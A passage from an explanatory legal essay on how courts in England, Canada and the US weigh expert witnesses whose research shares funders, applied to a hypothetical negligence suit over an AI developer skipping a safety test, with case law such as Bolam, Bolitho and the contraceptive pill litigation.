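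The judge could also appoint an expert under Rule 706 and tell the jury about the appointment. Both sides could still cross-examine that expert and call their own. Judges seldom do this, for reasons Robertson and Yokum describe as cultural and economic. The success of blinded experts suggests that jurors would give a court's expert considerable weight, perhaps too much, since appointment by the judge removes the party's influence but doesn't change who funds the expert's research. A judge who appoints an expert should therefore ask for the same funding records that the parties would demand from A or B, and tell the jury about any tie that matters.

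## When a whole school of expert opinion has the same funders

Suppose that twenty researchers agree with Expert A that the safety test was unsound, and that AI developers fund nearly all of them. Another twenty agree with Expert B that a careful developer should run the test, and nearly all of them depend on one philanthropy. Each side will want to tell the court how many qualified people share its expert's view. In England, a defendant may escape liability by showing that respectable professionals approve of what it did.

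### The rule in *Bolam*

John Bolam received electroconvulsive therapy for depression at Friern Hospital in London. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors would have used a relaxant, while others thought it too dangerous. In 1957 Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by "a responsible body of medical men" skilled in that work is not negligent. The jury found for the hospital. According to isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, lawyers widely accept McNair's direction as the test of professional negligence in all fields.

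The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule strictly in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*. Two consultants had operated on a woman to look for Hodgkin's disease without waiting for the result of a tuberculosis test. Lord Scarman held that a competent body of opinion against their decision did not prove negligence if an equally competent body supported it, even when the judge found the critics more persuasive.

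Under this rule, a developer that skipped the safety test needs one responsible body of opinion to support it. The claimant has to show that no such body exists, and B's twenty colleagues cannot show that just by disagreeing with A's colleagues.

English judges might not apply the rule to AI developers. Testing an AI agent takes special skill, but nobody licenses the people who do it, and a judge might see the decision to release an agent as a commercial choice about cost and speed. The judge would then ask what a reasonable company would have done. Evidence of what other developers did would still help but would not be a complete defence.

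*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited the protection that *Bolam* gives. A two-year-old boy in hospital had severe trouble breathing, and the doctor responsible for him did not come. He suffered brain damage and later died. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, so the House of Lords had to consider whether leaving him without a tube would have been negligent, a question on which experts disagreed.

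Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a defendant with expert support can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the body of opinion is "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He thought that agreement among distinguished experts would usually show that an opinion was reasonable, and that an opinion would fail logical analysis only in rare cases. The opinion in *Bolitho* withstood that analysis, since inserting the tube was itself a major and risky procedure, and the defence won. But experts now have to be ready to give and defend their reasons, as the Hong Kong Polytechnic University summary of the case points out.

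### Whether shared funding makes a body less responsible

If *Bolam* covers AI developers, it gives them a reason to fund researchers who think expensive tests are unnecessary. A developer could then cite those researchers' opinions to show that skipping a test was acceptable, and the industry would be setting its own standard of care. A claimant could argue that researchers who all depend on potential defendants for funding are not a "responsible body" in McNair's sense.

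The same argument can apply to a philanthropy's grantees. Suppose a developer suddenly shuts down its agents because it fears a catastrophe, and a hospital that relied on them sues. The developer calls as expert witnesses researchers who approve of early shutdowns, all funded by a philanthropy that campaigns for them. The hospital could object that the movement for early shutdowns created the professional approval that the developer, its ally, now relies on.

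English law gives both defendants a good answer. McNair did not ask whether the doctors who supported Bolam's hospital were disinterested, and they were not, since every doctor benefits from a rule that makes doctors harder to sue. Requiring experts to be disinterested would also exclude nearly everyone in AI safety, on both sides. Under *Bolitho*, a judge can already reject a body of opinion for bad reasoning, which is a more direct test than asking who paid for it.

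That last point is weaker when nearly everyone in a field has the same funders. Judges usually rely on an opposing expert to find the gap in a technical argument, and there may be no such expert. In *The fight that can't be won*, Robins quotes Mark Harvey, a solicitor who was suing drug companies over antidepressants. Harvey said the first difficulty in such cases was finding a helpful expert, because nearly all of them received industry money and those who did speak out lost their funding. Harvey had an interest in the dispute, but if he was right, a court could mistake the silence of potential critics for agreement.

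A judge should rely less readily on Lord Browne-Wilkinson's usual assumption that an opinion is reasonable if distinguished experts hold it when those experts share a funder. The assumption is strongest when the experts formed their views separately. If one funder supports them all, the judge has reason to examine their arguments before giving weight to their agreement. If the arguments are sound, the opinion is responsible regardless of who funded it.

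### How many independent opinions a group provides

Twenty experts who make the same mistakes give a court much less information than twenty who make different ones. Statisticians can express the difference as a number of independent opinions. Suppose that each of *n* experts estimates the share of dangerous agents that the safety test catches, and that their errors all have the same variance, *v*, a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the average correlation between two experts' errors is *r*, the average of all their estimates has this variance:

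*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts whose average would be as accurate as the group's:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. The table gives results for other groups.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts |
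|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

A group of any size counts as at most 1/*r* independent opinions, which is 3.3 when the correlation *r* is 0.3. A lawyer who already has twenty such experts therefore gains almost nothing from another eighty. Drawing experts from different schools helps much more. If ten experts come from each of two schools, with a correlation of 0.3 within each school and none between them, the twenty count as 5.4 independent opinions, compared with 3 if they all came from one school.

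Nobody knows the value of *r* for AI safety experts, whether they are funded by developers or philanthropies. The figure of 0.3 is only an example. Measuring *r* would require recording many experts' predictions about agents, waiting for the outcomes, and checking whether experts with the same funder were wrong in the same direction. Until that is done, a lawyer who tells a court that twenty experts "really count as three" has no measurement to support that number.

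A lawyer also can't work out *r* from how often the experts agree, because the formula concerns their errors. Twenty people may agree because they have all read the same good study and are right. Shared training or shared data can also make them agree, and can lead them into the same mistakes even if they have never had a funder in common. If ten laboratories all relied on the defendant's customer records, and the records left out half the break-ins, all ten would probably misjudge the test in the same way, whether or not they had taken the defendant's money.

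There is reason to suspect correlated errors among both industry-funded and philanthropy-funded experts. Developers compete and may want different findings, which should make errors less correlated among the researchers they fund, but each developer controls the data on its own agents. Philanthropies are fewer, and they often choose people who share their worries. Those people would still share assumptions if the funding stopped, so changing the funding would not necessarily make their errors more varied.

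Even a reliable value of *r* would have limited effect under *Bolam*, because a responsible body of opinion need not be large. The Court of Appeal held this in *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), where it accepted a body of about eleven specialist spinal surgeons in a country with over a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons. If A's twenty colleagues count as only three independent opinions, that may still be enough for the defence. Pennsylvania has a similar rule for doctors but requires support from a "considerable number" of respected professionals, so a claimant there would have a better reason to argue that a school is smaller than it looks.

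### Duties of independence in England and Canada

English and Canadian judges also require each expert to be independent individually. The classic English statement of experts' duties comes from *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), a dispute over whether shipowners had deliberately wrecked their vessel. After an 87-day trial, Mr Justice Cresswell blamed part of its length on experts who misunderstood their duties, which he then listed. The Supreme Court of Canada quoted the first two in *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Company Limited* (2015). The first is that expert evidence should be, and should look like, the expert's own work, unaffected by the needs of the lawsuit. The second is that the expert should give the court objective help and "never assume the role of an advocate". The Court of Appeal reversed Cresswell's decision about the ship but endorsed his list.

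The Court of Appeal considered experts' financial interests in *Factortame (No 8)* (2002). A firm of accountants had agreed to work on fishing companies' claims against the British government for 8% of whatever the companies recovered. The accountants had not given the main expert evidence, and the court upheld the agreement. Lord Phillips said that an expert should preferably have no actual or apparent interest in the outcome, but that having one did not automatically make the expert's evidence inadmissible.

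In *Toth v Jarman* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that parties should disclose an expert's possible conflict of interest early so that the court can decide whether it matters. The parents of a boy who had died had sued his doctor, and nobody had told them that the defence expert had sat on a committee of the organisation paying for the doctor's defence. The court let the verdict stand, partly because the expert had left the committee before the trial.

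A party can lose a case because its expert did not disclose a connection. Phillip, writing for the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, describes a district judge's claim against a Dr Barker, who had declared her brain scan normal in 1999. Twelve years later she had an aneurysm that left her partly blind and paralysed. The defence expert, Dr Molyneux, reported no conflict before trial, but it then emerged that he had helped to train Barker and had written a paper with him. The trial judge admitted Molyneux's evidence but gave it much less weight, and found Barker negligent. If Molyneux had disclosed the connection at the start, the defence could have looked for another expert.

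In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016) the UK Supreme Court made impartiality one of four considerations in deciding whether to admit an expert. The others are whether the evidence will assist the court, whether the witness has the necessary knowledge, and whether there is a reliable body of knowledge behind the opinion. A home carer in Glasgow had slipped on an icy path, and an engineer testified for her about attachments that stop shoes slipping. 2 Hare Court (2016), a set of London barristers' chambers, reports that although the case was Scottish, the justices saw a similar approach in many common-law countries. The requirement for a reliable body of knowledge could be a problem for both A and B, since a judge might doubt that anyone yet knows how to predict an agent's behaviour from a test.

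Canada has the most explicit rule. In *White Burgess*, Justice Thomas Cromwell of the Supreme Court of Canada held that an expert must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that one who isn't should not testify at all. The "acid test", he wrote, is whether the opinion would stay the same whichever party had hired the expert. In that case, shareholders sued their company's former auditors for negligence after another accounting firm found problems with the auditors' work. The shareholders then hired an expert from a different office of that second firm. The first judge excluded her because of the firm's involvement, but the Supreme Court let her testify.

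An expert who acknowledges this duty will normally pass. If the other side shows a realistic concern that the expert can't meet the duty, the party calling the expert must prove that the expert can. Judges should exclude an expert at this stage only in very clear cases, and a reasonable observer's suspicion of bias is not enough. Cromwell's examples of experts Canadian courts had excluded include a defence lawyer's father and an expert who would receive 40% of his pay only if his side won. Even after an expert passes, a judge can exclude testimony that would do the trial more harm than good.

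Federal judges in the United States treat an expert's independence as a matter of weight, as Cromwell noted, citing *Tagatz*, and leave cross-examiners to expose conflicts. The Canadian and American approaches usually lead to the same result. Expert A would probably be allowed to testify in Toronto and San Francisco, and lawyers in both cities would ask about the grants.

The duties of independence also do little about funding that a whole school shares. The acid test identifies an expert who would change sides for a fee, like the forensic psychologists whose scores depended on who they thought had hired them. But if ten years of developer grants have made A sceptical of safety tests, A would be just as sceptical when working for the claimant and would pass, as would B. To find out whether shared money has distorted a school's opinion, a judge has to look at the research.

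### Industry money in the pill litigation

An English judge had to do that in *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002). In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines had warned doctors that three unpublished studies linked third-generation contraceptive pills to about twice the blood clot risk of second-generation pills. Ninety-nine claims against three drug companies followed. CMS Law-Now's *XYZ & Others v Schering Healthcare, Organon and Wyeth* (2002) explains that Mr Justice Mackay first had to decide whether the newer pills more than doubled the risk. If they did, more than half of the women who had clots on the newer pills would have avoided them on the older ones, so each claimant could say that the newer pill had probably caused hers. If the newer pills carried 1.7 times the risk, only about 41 in every 100 would have avoided a clot (0.7 / 1.7), and every claim would fail.

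Scientists had already been arguing about who paid for the research. Two groups, one led by Richard Farmer and one by Hershel Jick, had used the same British database of patient records and reached opposite conclusions. The drug companies had funded Farmer. In replies to Skegg's *Pitfalls of pharmacoepidemiology* (2000), a *BMJ* editorial, the companies objected to the growing habit of attributing such conflicts to funding. They said they had given Farmer unrestricted grants and had no influence over his methods or manuscripts, that an international scientific board had overseen his main study, and that they would accept an independent audit of all the research on both sides.

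Walter Spitzer and Lothar Heinemann, who had led another industry-funded study, made a similar offer in the same exchange, inviting university or government scientists to inspect their questionnaires, databases and analysis plans. They added that only manufacturers could afford safety studies on this scale. An offer to open the records is a much better answer to a charge of bias than a statement of good intentions, but auditors will find a poor choice of question or comparison only if they look for one.

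At the trial, Mackay heard ten experts in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. English courts usually order opposing experts to meet and narrow their differences, but he and the lawyers thought these ten were too entrenched for a meeting to help. According to Mondaq's *XYZ and Others v Schering Organon and John Wyeth and Brother Ltd*, he described their debate as "almost rancorous in tone". He rejected the claimants' description of the companies' witnesses as eccentric mercenaries, cut off from the rest of scientific opinion.

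Mackay then compared the studies. The one he found "the most compelling evidence in the case" used Cox regression, which compares how soon an event happens in different groups while allowing for other differences between them. The researchers accounted for each woman's full history of pill use. Without that adjustment, a newer brand can look more dangerous than it is, because more of its users started recently and clots are most common soon after a woman starts the pill. The analysis showed no difference in risk, and Mackay found that the newer pills probably carried no extra risk. He added that without this study he would have put the ratio at 1.7, so the claimants would have lost anyway.

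Robins reports that the defendants had funded the study that the judge, Mackay, preferred. Neither law firm's account mentions him giving it less weight because of the funding. The claimants had four studies showing roughly a doubling of risk, and their solicitor, Martyn Day, complained that Mackay had decided the case on one study. Day wanted judges to sit with one or two independent scientists.

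Later research suggests that Day had a point about the science. A 2014 Cochrane review found that the risk with the newer pills was about 50% to 80% higher than with comparable older ones. Mackay's main finding, which relied on the companies' study, now looks too favourable to them, while his alternative figure of 1.7 looks about right. He was justified in refusing to treat the companies' experts as mercenaries, but he could have done that without trusting the companies' best study so completely. Because he also made the alternative finding, his decision didn't depend on that study.

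### Experts A and B under each system

In England, a judge would normally try the claim against the developer without a jury. A's report would have to acknowledge that A's duty to the court overrides any duty to the developer, and A should disclose the developer's grants early to avoid Molyneux's mistake. In the United States, the claimant might have to ask about those grants at a deposition.

If *Bolam* applied, the claimant would gain little by pointing out that developers fund A's school. An attack under *Bolitho*, using A's own figures, would be more promising. The test caught 34 dangerous agents and raised 30 false alarms. If checking each alarm by hand took a day, a developer would have spent about two days for every dangerous agent it found. If A and A's colleagues rejected the test because of its false alarms without considering hand checks, they had not properly weighed its risks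 and benefits, and the judge could hold that their opinion did not withstand logical analysis. Their funding might explain why nobody in the group raised hand checks, but the claimant's argument would not depend on the funding.

B's evidence that two developers ran the full test would help prove that the test was practical, but it would not prove negligence if A's opinion withstood challenge. The developer's lawyer would so have little need to attack B's philanthropic funding, unless the judge decided that *Bolam* did not apply and had to choose between the two experts. The judge could then take Mackay's precaution of saying what the result would be without A's paper. The false-alarm rate would hardly change, because the publicly funded laboratory found almost the same rate.

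A Canadian judge would probably admit both experts. B is slightly more likely to be excluded than A, because Canadian courts have excluded experts who behaved as advocates and B's institute promised a funder to "build the case" for compulsory testing. But the institute's paper opposing a different test should be enough to reassure the judge. A would be at serious risk of exclusion only if the money depended on the verdict, for instance if the defendant had promised the laboratory a new grant if the defence won.

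In the United States, both experts would testify if their methods satisfied Rule 702, and jurors would decide how much weight to give the agreement behind each of them. A cross-examiner can make a school look smaller without using the formula. The claimant's lawyer could ask A how many of the twenty researchers take money from developers, how many relied on the defendant's records, and who outside that group has reached the same conclusion. A could name the publicly funded laboratory, but only for the false-alarm rate, because that laboratory never said that a careful developer could skip the test.
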